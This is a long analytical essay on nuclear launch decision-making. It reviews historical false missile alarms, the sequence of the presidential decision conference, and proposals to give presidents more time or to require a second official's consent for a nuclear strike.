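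By then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that US bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had changed their alert level. Brown had an interest in playing the incident down, but his account is probably the better source because it comes from a top-secret memo to the president. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had somehow transferred its data to the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

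A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of the following summer. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines were working. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On May 28, 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and officers took no action.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the next alarm minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD said it saw nothing, and SAC's screen cleared, but then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched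 missiles, followed by another 220 shown as having already landed.

Officers at every command post soon concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer still went up a level to a Threat Assessment Conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The incident lasted more than half an hour. NORAD couldn't see the cause because its own screens showed no missiles, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

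Three days later, the error recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce it. A software fix installed after June 3 failed to stop the false data, and SAC again told its crews to start their engines. This time the alarm did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Afterwards, NORAD changed the test message to remove missile numbers. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

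The best-known story from this period is hard to date. Odom is said to have woken Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom reportedly called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June, but in the version published by Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, exercise tapes caused the alarm, which fits November. The story was published years later and secondhand, so it is weak evidence of how close anyone came to recommending a strike.

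### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

A Soviet warning went through more stages than an American one. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that an alarm would pass from the warning system to the General Staff, whose duty officer would set up a call with the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command". Because the forces were physically unable to launch in peacetime, this command connected the links through which a launch order could travel, but it did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

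On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, checked for visual confirmation and then told the higher command center that the alarm was false. He apparently also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Several command centers stood between Petrov and the Soviet leaders, and the procedure called for more evidence than the satellite data. The usual account, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, assumes the leaders would have launched on that data alone. Petrov still needed courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers did the assessing. Nobody knows what the officers above him would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

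In January 1995 Russian radars detected the launch of a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service. This is the only one of these alarms known to have reached a head of state before anyone had ruled it out. The radars had made no error. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. The rocket's path then took it away from Russia. It is hard to establish who first doubted the warning, because documents on Soviet and Russian incidents are "virtually nonexistent", according to Podvig.

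Podvig believes the basic Russian procedure is still much the same, which would mean Yeltsin was several steps from a launch. Russia's published doctrine has since become more worrying. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a mass launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects this may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

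### Good checks or good luck

Officials at the time took the American alarms as proof that the system worked. Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized that the data were false and had done nothing irreversible. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. But in another memo that month, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown called the situation "very serious" and admitted that the failures had weakened his own confidence in the computers.

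Critics focus on how people behaved before the alarms ended. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig argues that officers followed checklists over their own judgment. They gave weight to a screen full of random numbers even though they could see that the sensors showed nothing. On June 6 SAC sent crews to their aircraft again, although the same fault had caused a false alarm three days earlier. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, adds that the same alarms could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

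The November and June alarms support the officials more than the critics usually admit. Officers rejected them because working sensors showed nothing, which is how the system was designed to work. With the invented numbers above, the chance of attack stays at about 1% even in a crisis if a second sensor detects nothing. The other cases are less reassuring. In October 1979, procedure technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to call a higher-level conference that would have included Brzezinski and Brown. The officer rightly held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The March 1980 and 1995 alarms involved real rockets, so people had to judge what the rockets were for.

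There have also been too few serious alarms to prove much. This section has described seven, not counting the six-second one in May 1980 and the brief radar errors. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of ending in a disastrous decision, the chance of getting through all seven without one would have been about 48%.

All of these alarms were false, so nobody knows how well the same people would recognize a real attack, especially one that began with confusing data, a possibility that troubled Hart and Goldwater. A warning team that learns to be skeptical gets better at catching faults but may be slower to recognize a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

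### Weapons and damage that weaken the checks

This warning system is well suited to ballistic missiles, which have a bright launch, a high path and a fairly predictable landing point. A cruise missile, which is more like a small pilotless jet, is harder to detect. It has no long rocket burn for satellites to detect, and it flies low, where hills and the curve of the Earth hide it from ground radars. Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, so the first sign of such an attack might be an explosion.

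A rocket launches a hypersonic glide weapon, so satellites should detect the start of its flight. The weapon then glides at a lower altitude than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars pick it up later. Because it can also change course, analysts can't predict its target from the early part of its path. A warning team might be sure that a weapon was coming but unable to say whether it was heading for Washington, a missile field or an air base in another country. The team also couldn't tell from sensor data whether the weapon carried a nuclear warhead.

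These gaps make a quiet radar weaker evidence that there is no attack. In the invented example, one alarm in a crisis means a 50% chance of attack, and a second sensor that finds nothing lowers this to 1%. If the second sensor has only a 20% chance of detecting this type of weapon, finding nothing lowers the figure only to 44%. If someone has destroyed the sensor, the figure stays at 50%.

Hart and Goldwater expected missiles from submarines to destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, leaving the military dependent on whatever survived, mostly aircraft that had taken off in time. A conventional war could do similar damage before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that many NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional operations. An enemy might therefore attack one for purely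 conventional reasons, and the people on the call would have to consider whether the attack was meant to blind them before a nuclear strike. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI to help combine data from different sensors and reduce false alarms, but software can't restore the data lost when sensors are destroyed.

Chambers and colleagues recommend sensors that are harder to disable. They worry most about decision time in an attack aimed at the national leadership. They also want officials to settle in advance what a president would need to know after a nuclear explosion and how soon, so that staff aren't working out the questions while the president waits.

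## What happens in the conference, from briefing to order

Once the president is on the line, officers connect the advisers, and a commander describes the threat and presents the options. The president asks questions and chooses. An officer then confirms the president's identity, and a command center drafts and sends the order. The public knows these steps mainly from former officials and from Blair, whose minute-by-minute accounts are reconstructions.

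### From the first voice to the order

A president can take the call almost anywhere, even in a car or on an aircraft. The advisers have probably conferred already. According to Chambers and colleagues, any senior participant can convene a conference, and many conferences never involve the president. In notes to his timeline, Blair says officers would try to connect the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (or the vice chairman) and about ten others. He includes the secretary of state and the national security adviser, who are not on the official lists.

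The STRATCOM commander always briefs the options and usually describes the threat too, though the NORAD commander may do that part. In Blair's account, the "consequences" of each option are mainly the number of civilians who would die in Russia. The STRATCOM commander also recommends an option, so one person may do all of this in about a minute.

The other advisers' role is less clear. Blair says they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Kehler (2017) describes a more active group in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*. He told senators that he, the defense secretary, the chairman and others had shared a duty to "pose the hard questions" before giving military advice, and that lawyers work with commanders at every step. Both accounts could be right, because senior officers might settle their doubts among themselves before the president joins. In a surprise attack, they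 would have almost no time to do so.

The president then names an option or, if time permits, asks STRATCOM to prepare another. An officer at the Pentagon's command center asks for proof of identity, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The exchange takes a few seconds and confirms only who is speaking, not whether the order is wise or lawful.

Former officials and analysts disagree about the defense secretary's role. McKeon (2017), a former Pentagon policy chief, testified in *Statement of Brian P. McKeon* that the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to STRATCOM, or to European Command for shorter-range weapons in Europe. Blair (2018) says in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the secretary gives advice only if asked and does not confirm the order. The historian Wellerstein (2019) writes in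 *NC3 Decision Making* that William Perry, a former defense secretary, has backed this view. McKeon was probably describing the formal lines of authority, while Blair was describing the route the order would take.

Staff at the Pentagon's command center listen to the whole conversation and could start drafting the order before the president has finished deciding. The order, which is shorter than a tweet, goes directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews and to their superiors at the same time. The crews check it against codes they already hold to confirm that an authorized command center sent it. They rely on the center's staff to have identified the president.

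An adviser who thinks an order is unlawful therefore has to object during the conference. According to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* (2017), Kehler said he would have told the president "I'm not ready to proceed", but admitted he didn't know what would happen next. Once the order has gone out, STRATCOM could try to cancel it, but Blair thinks the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

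Kehler's written statement says that the president can "terminate nuclear operations when necessary", but the Congressional Research Service reports Blair's view that nobody can reverse the order. The two men may be thinking of different weapons. Bombers based in the United States would need eight hours or more to reach their firing points, so a president could presumably stop them, but not a missile already in flight.

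### The chairman's part

In a 2021 memo, Milley wrote that the chairman is in the chain of communication, the route by which information and orders travel, but not in the chain of command. He said a presidential directive and a Defense Department instruction put the chairman in the chain of communication so that he could fulfill his legal duty to advise the president.

His memo quotes a rule that messages from the president to the military commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". That exception lets a president leave the chairman out. Blair adds that the command center, which belongs to the chairman's organization, would write and send a launch order without the chairman's direct involvement.

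Milley clearly thought he should be on the call. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* quotes him telling officers, "You've got to make sure that the right people are on the net." PBS reported that he had everyone at a January 2021 meeting confirm that they would call him if the president gave any nuclear order. A defense official told PBS this was a routine quarterly check-in. In his memo, Milley says that after speaking to Pelosi he called a short meeting to "refresh on these procedures", which his staff practiced every day. It isn't certain that this was the same meeting.

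Milley denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command, but the Arms Control Association objected that he had publicly declared that he must be "in the loop" after a president ordered a launch. Both descriptions are fair. Asking officers to follow a procedure that includes the chairman doesn't give him a veto, but he could have delayed an order if those officers believed they had to wait for him.

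### Minutes for a 30-minute and a 15-minute flight

Blair estimated how long each step would take if Russia launched missiles from its own territory. The table uses his clock times to show how the available minutes would be divided among the steps. The last column uses the same step lengths to calculate the timing for a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, such as one from a submarine near the US coast. All the figures are reconstructions, not official response times.

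| Step | 30-minute flight (Blair's estimates) | 15-minute flight (same step lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and make a first assessment | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reach the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Brief the threat and the options | 1 | 1 |
| **Update, deliberate and consult** | **7** | **2** |
| Choose an option and confirm identity | 1 | 1 |
| Draft and send the order | 2 | 2 |
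| Crews check the order and prepare | 2 | After the first explosions |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 | After the first explosions |
| Time left before the last warheads arrive | 3 | 0 |

The president would spend part of the seven minutes listening to updates, because the radar reports would arrive during that time. If each of the eleven advisers on Blair's list spoke for 30 seconds, they would take up five and a half minutes, leaving about 90 seconds for the updates, any questions and the decision.

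With a 15-minute flight, the two minutes for deliberation would leave just enough time to get an order out before the first explosions, but the land-based missiles would still be in their silos when those explosions came. If officers reached the president in two minutes instead of five and cut the briefing to 30 seconds, the president would have five and a half minutes to deliberate. This is close to Blair's 2018 estimate that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last as little as 30 seconds and the president would have "six minutes or less" to decide.

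These numbers are not very precise. In 2018 Blair wrote that up to 400 land-based missiles could be in the air less than five minutes after the president's order. In his 2019 timeline, the last one leaves about ten minutes after the president chooses. The difference between the two estimates is most of the seven minutes he gives the president to think. The exact figure matters less than the fact that in every version the president has less than ten minutes to think.

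The deadline also applies only to a launch under attack. In Blair's timeline, submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after warheads have hit the United States, so using the submarines doesn't depend on meeting the deadline.

### A less fixed sequence

Chambers and colleagues object to the usual picture of a fast, fixed sequence from warning to options to launch, and cite Blair's work as an example of that picture. They describe a loop in which the options change as the assessment improves. For example, if radar detects three missiles after satellite data had suggested thirty, the commander should stop briefing the responses to a massive attack and explain what three missiles might mean.

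They also deny that the procedure assumes a launch. Even after warning of a large attack, they write, an order to use nuclear weapons is "possible, but not prescribed as the default option". A president can take any amount of time to decide, although some options will disappear in the meantime.

By 2019 the military had rewritten parts of the scripts in a tone that Chambers and colleagues describe as "more conversational and less interrogative". The older scripts presumably took the president through set questions in language familiar to the officers asking them. The military also trained the people who manage the calls to lead a discussion.

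Blair had a much darker view of the same calls. He wrote that officers still practiced "jamming" the president, or pressing him for a quick order to retaliate, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launching at the first warning. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that planners had built a process that would "drive the president invariably toward a decision" to launch before the first warheads arrived. The Congressional Research Service quotes a milder comment from Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

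Chambers and colleagues had better access to official documents, but they were working for the Defense Department, which had an interest in a reassuring answer. Butler knew the system from the inside, but his account describes an earlier period. The accounts also disagree less than they seem to, because Chambers and colleagues accept that the conference must still allow a very quick decision in the worst case. They recommend that officials make sure the procedure does not push the president toward one, which suggests that the danger remains. A script that puts less pressure on the president probably helps, but the commander still has about a minute to read it.

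### What a president could choose

In the 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, a naval officer carrying the satchel tells the president that the strike options come in "rare, medium, and well done". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these options leave out the one it considers best, not responding immediately with nuclear weapons. It argues that in a real crisis, the president would have to be the one to suggest this.

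The range of real choices is wider than any list of strikes.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch land-based missiles before warheads destroy them | Uses weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy; may limit further attacks | Depends on warning alone, and nobody can recall the missiles |
| Order a limited nuclear strike | May convince the enemy that using more nuclear weapons would cost too much | Could kill many civilians and provoke a larger attack |
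| Wait for more information | Later reports may reveal an error, a smaller attack or a different target | Vulnerable forces or communications may not last |
| Ride out the attack and then decide | Removes the risk of answering a false alarm; the submarines very likely survive | The president or a successor must survive and be able to reach the forces |
| Attack with non-nuclear weapons | Responds with force without adding to the nuclear war | The United States has few such weapons that can hit strategic targets quickly |
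| Respond with diplomacy or economic pressure | Keeps allies together and gives the enemy a way to stop | Works slowly, and may not prevent the next strike |
| Do nothing | The right answer to a false alarm, and possibly to an accidental launch | After a deliberate attack, may encourage another |

A president may have good reason to ride out an attack before retaliating. Firing US missiles would not stop the warheads already on their way, so a quick launch could save American lives only by preventing later attacks. The risk of waiting depends on the size of the attack. If only a few silos are under threat, the United States would keep hundreds of land-based missiles as well as its submarines, and Chambers and colleagues see little pressure to hurry. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to destroy most US nuclear forces, which they consider extremely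 unlikely. Blair estimated in 2018 that the two submarines usually ready to fire in the Pacific could launch about 200 warheads between them.

But the military has historically disliked absorbing a first strike. The president might be among the first people killed, and a successor would have to take over with damaged communications and little idea of what had happened. A president who expected to die within minutes, or who doubted that an order would get through later, might reasonably see waiting as leaving the response to someone else. The case for riding out an attack therefore depends partly on how well communications would survive.

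A non-nuclear or diplomatic response makes most sense after a single nuclear explosion abroad. Chambers and colleagues think such a response could sometimes achieve the United States' aims, including restoring the international consensus against using nuclear weapons. They also warn that a president who did not trust the intelligence might decide against a strike that would have prevented a second attack. They advise asking what would probably happen if the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the time available.

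### The slower route in a regional war

If the president had hours or days to decide, the decision would move largely to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. Its staff committees would bring in departments that have little or no say in a ten-minute call. Each president organizes the council differently, and some might prefer to talk privately to two or three trusted people. Conferences would continue alongside the council's meetings, partly because some commanders would be overseas.

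The president would also need different information. Advisers would want to know why the enemy had fired (which sensors can't detect), how many people had died, the state of both sides' nuclear forces, and how the public and the allies were reacting. Much of this would come from separate agencies at different speeds, and some early reports would be wrong.

McKeon expects that a president would consult the leaders of key allies, especially those in the region, if time and circumstances permitted. Chambers and colleagues add that US and allied military staffs might also have to coordinate. Consulting allies can change the decision, because an ally may have troops near a target or may refuse to let aircraft take off from its territory.

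Consultation takes time, and the enemy may be counting on the delay. Chambers and colleagues give the example of Russia using a nuclear weapon in a war over the Baltic states, believing that NATO would argue for too long and then fall apart. The risks of waiting would grow gradually, and advisers could easily disagree about how fast.

Consider again the invented Country X, which has exploded one nuclear weapon over US forces. Three hours later, the STRATCOM commander offers the president nuclear strikes on one air base, three air bases or every military airfield. The president asks whether the nuclear-armed aircraft are still at the bases, and nobody knows. The president rejects all three options and gives new instructions:

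- The aim is to prevent a second nuclear attack, not to punish the first.
- Expected civilian deaths must stay below 1,000.
- At least one option must be non-nuclear.
- Two allied leaders must hear the plan before any strike.

STRATCOM and the regional command work through the night. New satellite images show that the aircraft have moved from the three bases to a remote airfield. One ally refuses to host a nuclear strike but offers its bases for a conventional one. Fourteen hours after the first call, the president sees a second set of options. A conventional missile attack has a 70% chance of closing the remote airfield. One small nuclear weapon has a 95% chance but is expected to kill 300 to 900 civilians. The third option is to warn Country X and send more US submarines to sea, without striking yet. The president orders the conventional attack and keeps the nuclear option ready in case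 that attack fails.

The original three-base strike would have killed an estimated 20,000 to 60,000 civilians and missed the aircraft. But the president was fortunate that Country X did not use a second weapon during the night. If it had, waiting would have looked like a terrible mistake, even if none of the first three options could have prevented the second attack.

### How the call could go wrong

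Missing advisers should be the easiest failure to notice, because someone can read out a list of names. Blair reports that in exercises, and in real incidents involving missile launches by North Korea and other countries, officers often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. He also says presidents have been told about ambiguous threats multiple times in this period. This is hard to reconcile with Huessy's claim that no missile attack conference has brought in a president, unless these calls had a different name.

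An adviser can also lose the connection during the conference, and others may then mistake silence for agreement. If the defense secretary says nothing after the STRATCOM commander's recommendation, the president needs to know whether the secretary agrees or has been cut off. Secure communications are much less reliable when the president is traveling or when guards are moving the president to safety, as they probably would be during an attack. The satchel may not help restore contact. The Congressional Research Service says it contains communication tools, but a caption in Blair's 2018 article says it doesn't. The military has backup command centers on the ground and in the air, but they can't reconnect an adviser whom nobody can locate.

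Confusion caused by jargon is harder to detect, because a president may be embarrassed to admit it. Chambers and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar language and procedures may confuse even officials who make good decisions under pressure. One sign would be that the president picks an option by its name or number without saying what it would do. A simple test is to ask the president to describe the choice in ordinary words, such as "destroy these three airfields, and accept that up to 60,000 people may die". If the briefer has to correct the description, the president did not understand the option.

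Pressure to choose can be subtle. A commander who keeps repeating how many minutes remain may be giving useful information, but should also say which options will expire at the deadline and which will not. Otherwise the president may think the chance to respond at all is about to disappear. A briefing that offers only strikes is another sign of pressure. Haste can also cause mistakes after the president has chosen. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one, but he gives no date or outcome.

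False certainty may be the hardest failure to spot, because the call would sound calm and competent. A briefer might give one casualty figure without a range, or describe the enemy's intentions as observed fact, and nobody would disagree. Wellerstein similarly argues that a terrible decision could just as well come from a sane president with bad judgment and aggressive advisers during a real crisis as from a "crazy president". People who fear a crazy president imagine an obviously insane order that everyone would recognize and refuse. The sane president's order would pass the identity check and might well pass the legal review too. A president with one minute to spare could ask someone on the call to give the best reasons for thinking the briefing is wrong.

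## Proposals for more time or a second person's consent

A president could make a disastrous nuclear decision because of a false warning or bad judgment. Reformers who fear that a false warning will mislead the president mostly want more time for the decision, while those who fear a reckless or unstable president want to require someone else's consent. But an extra hour would not stop a president who was determined to strike, and a second official who saw the same false warning in the same five minutes might well make the same mistake.

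### The study Congress ordered

In 2018 the House of Representatives wanted a study of how to rely less on launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, section 1669 of the annual defense act asked more neutrally for the benefits and risks of giving the president more time to decide. The Defense Department gave the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research center, where Chambers and colleagues tried out their ideas on experts in a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They described four ways to relieve the pressure:

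- Get information earlier, so that the president has longer to think.
- Use the available time better.
- Reduce the need to decide quickly.
- Give up the option of deciding quickly.

They recommended the first three and rejected the last.

Even perfect missile sensors would add only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues saw more to gain from detecting signs of preparation before a launch, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the daily routine of Soviet forces well enough to spot a change, but that skill has faded. They accept that analysts might read too much into what they see, but consider the harm limited because an early signal would lead to planning rather than a strike. This seems to understate the risk, because a mistaken report that war was coming would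 make the next false alarm much more convincing. In the invented warning example, moving from a calm period to a crisis raised the chance that a single alarm was real from 0.1% to 50%.

The proposed crisis handbook, or "nuclear crisis compendium", is meant to save time by settling questions in advance. For each nuclear-armed adversary, it would describe the country's weapons, their place in its strategy and the ways a war might turn nuclear. It would also list the decisions a president might face, the information each would require and the process for consulting allies. Each new administration would write its own version while reviewing nuclear policy, so military planners would learn which responses the president would never consider, something planners in Carter's time had to guess. Preparing the handbook would mainly take staff time, but a president's views in a quiet first year may change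 in a real crisis.

Chambers and colleagues suggested training advisers during presidential transitions or in a yearly exercise. Transition briefings already cover nuclear weapons, but they focus more on forces and procedures than on decisions in a crisis. If the president can't attend an exercise, a former elected official or a close confidant could play the part, which would at least give the officers practice in talking to a politician. Chambers and colleagues also called for several separate communication routes, so that losing one doesn't remove an adviser from the call. They judged that better preparation and procedures would bring the most benefit for the least money.

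Reducing the need for a quick decision costs more. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile, which an attacker would struggle to find, partly because it would give a president longer to decide. It chose to replace the existing silo missiles instead. Chambers and colleagues wanted the replacement's design to allow for a mobile version, and wanted the military to practice sending extra submarines to sea and protecting its bombers. They emphasized communications that survive an attack even more, since a president who trusts that a later order will get through has less reason to give one immediately.

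### Whether to keep missiles ready to launch

Giving up prompt launch could mean a secret or public change of policy, or a physical change, called de-alerting, that makes a weapon unusable for hours or days. Chambers and colleagues opposed all of these, mainly because they believe prompt launch deters Russia. A Russian planner can't be sure that the American missiles will still be in their silos when the warheads arrive, or that a president with minutes to decide will hold back. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review had also rejected de-alerting. William Perry co-chaired the commission, but by 2019 Wellerstein listed him among those who thought the United States should be confident enough to absorb a first strike before responding.

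Blair wanted to go further than de-alerting and scrap the silo missiles. He called a six-minute deadline for the president "ridiculous", and blamed it on weapons and command posts that might not survive an attack. Under his plan, the country would rely on submarines, which can wait months for an order, and would make protecting communications its first spending priority. In an attack, officers would concentrate on getting the president and the possible successors to command centers that could survive, and the decision would come later.

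The study's most serious objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis the United States would want its missiles ready again, and Russia might strike before they were. Preparing the missiles could itself look like the start of an attack. Crews who no longer trained for daily launch duty would also be less skilled in a crisis, when mistakes would matter most.

The strength of this argument depends on which weapons lose their readiness. Suppose the United States de-alerted only its silo missiles, of which Blair counted up to 400, and kept its submarines as they are. Russia could destroy the silo missiles before anyone made them ready, but it could also do so today if the president chose to wait. The submarines could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues themselves think Russia could almost certainly not destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines.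 In a race to re-alert, the United States could therefore lose its silo missiles without being disarmed. De-alerting the submarines as well would be much riskier, because an attacker could count on hours without retaliation.

De-alerting only the silo missiles would still leave the danger of appearing to prepare for an attack. That danger already exists, because the United States would load its bombers and send more submarines to sea in a serious crisis. A rule against launching under attack, with no physical change to the missiles, would avoid the race over the silos, but other countries couldn't check it and a president could drop it in a moment. Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that adversaries would find out about a secret rule, and the United States would then lose the deterrent effect anyway.

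Whether the submarines are enough depends on the purpose of retaliation. Blair estimated that American plans contained more than 900 aim points in Russia, about 100 of them in greater Moscow. The roughly 200 warheads on the two submarines normally ready in the Pacific would cover about 22% of the Russian total, and submarines in the Atlantic would add to this. Losing the land-based missiles would seriously weaken a president's ability to carry out the whole plan, but the president could still destroy Moscow and Russia's other main cities. Nobody can measure which threat would be enough to deter Russian leaders.

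Chambers and colleagues add that hundreds of scattered silos force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, whereas without them a few bases would be the main targets. This is a good argument for having silos but a weaker one for launching from them quickly, because the attacker has to aim at them either way. Quick launch only makes the attacker unsure whether the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. It also brings some risk of a launch on false warning, which the IDA study calls extremely low and Blair called significant. While submarines remain so hard to find, the case against a rule to ride out an attack looks much weaker than the case against de-alerting the whole force.

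*Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president decides to retaliate while missiles are in flight but orders the military to wait until a set hour. Presumably the president could cancel the order if the alarm proved false, and the order would stand if the president died. This would do little for the silo missiles, which might be destroyed before the set hour. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

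An agreement with Russia to reduce readiness would remove some of the objections to the United States doing so alone, and Chambers and colleagues thought it might be worth pursuing. But Russia has shown little interest, and it depends more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States does.

### Who else would have to agree

Most proposals for a second person's consent apply only to striking first. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed that a president should need prior authorization from Congress to use nuclear weapons first. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, suggested requiring the consent of a majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders. Wellerstein doubts that either plan could work, and suspects that supporters of such plans want a ban on first use, since they don't expect Congress ever to approve a first strike.

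The current version in the U.S. Congress, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized that strike. An American attack counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. Retaliation would depend on two officials who have no formal say today. If both were dead or out of reach, even a reply to the destruction of an American city might count as first use. It is also unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as a strike under this wording. And if Country X exploded its weapon over American ships in the open ocean, the president might need a vote in Congress before replying.

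Another bill in the U.S. Congress, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require much less. The defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would not vote on the certificate, and it could arrive minutes before the launch. In practice, the main check on the president would be the secretary's willingness to sign. The bill exempts retaliation, a declared war and "a launch-on-warning scenario", so it would not apply to a launch prompted by a false alarm.

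The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that the defense secretary confirm that a first-use order came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals, partly because it would protect against a forged order. He warned that the attorney general would approve orders automatically unless lawyers had worked through the issues beforehand.

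Three analysts from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and campaign group, proposed instead that the first two people in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the House speaker, would both have to agree, according to Wellerstein. If officers couldn't reach them within a reasonable time, the president could decide alone. This plan has an advantage because a president can't fire either of them. A president could immediately fire a defense secretary or attorney general who refused to sign and, unless the law prevented it, ask a deputy more likely to agree.

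**How four consent proposals would work**

| Who must act | To strike first | After a nuclear attack | With missiles in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Must declare war and expressly authorize the strike | President decides once the defense secretary and chairman confirm the attack | Unclear |
| Defense secretary | Must certify the decision to congressional leaders | President decides alone | President decides alone |
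| Defense secretary and attorney general | Must confirm the order's source and its legality | President decides alone | Presumably the president alone |
| Vice president and speaker | Must both agree | Must both agree, if officers can reach them | Probably the president alone, for lack of time |

The hardest case for these plans is a threatened attack that has not yet begun. If American intelligence reported that Country X would fire a nuclear missile in three hours, a nuclear strike to prevent it would be first use, and Congress could hardly meet, hear the evidence and vote in time. The defense secretary could sign a certificate in minutes but would have little chance to check the intelligence. Blair raised this problem about an earlier version of the congressional bill. He also saw the opposite danger, that Congress might authorize nuclear use early in a crisis and leave the president free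 to make a terrible decision weeks later, when the situation had changed.

Rules limited to first use also no longer apply once somebody else has used a nuclear weapon. Wellerstein asks whether a terrorist bomb, or one missile that failed in flight, would give a president a "blank check". In the Country X example, the strike on three bases would have killed tens of thousands of people without hitting the aircraft it was meant to destroy. If the first explosion counted as an attack on an ally, none of the proposals limited to first use would have required anyone else to agree to the strike.

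### Speed, deterrence and the Constitution

The argument that a president must act quickly is strongest when missiles are in flight, and most of these proposals would let the president act alone then. The argument is much weaker against a rule for first use, because the United States would usually choose when to strike. The threatened attack by Country X is an exception, though probably a rare one.

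A better objection is that these proposals could weaken deterrence. A policy brief by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports the worry that a more complex procedure could delay a response to an imminent attack and make adversaries and allies doubt that one would come. An enemy might also hope to block a response by killing someone whose consent the president needed. Wellerstein answers that authority could revert to the president alone in circumstances defined beforehand. Someone would then have to declare the second person unreachable, and that shouldn't be the president, who might want to avoid asking for consent.

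Dumbacher points out that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them, even if the enemy has not used nuclear weapons first. If that promise depended on a vote in Congress, some allies might consider building their own nuclear weapons. Requiring only a certificate from the defense secretary would probably worry them much less.

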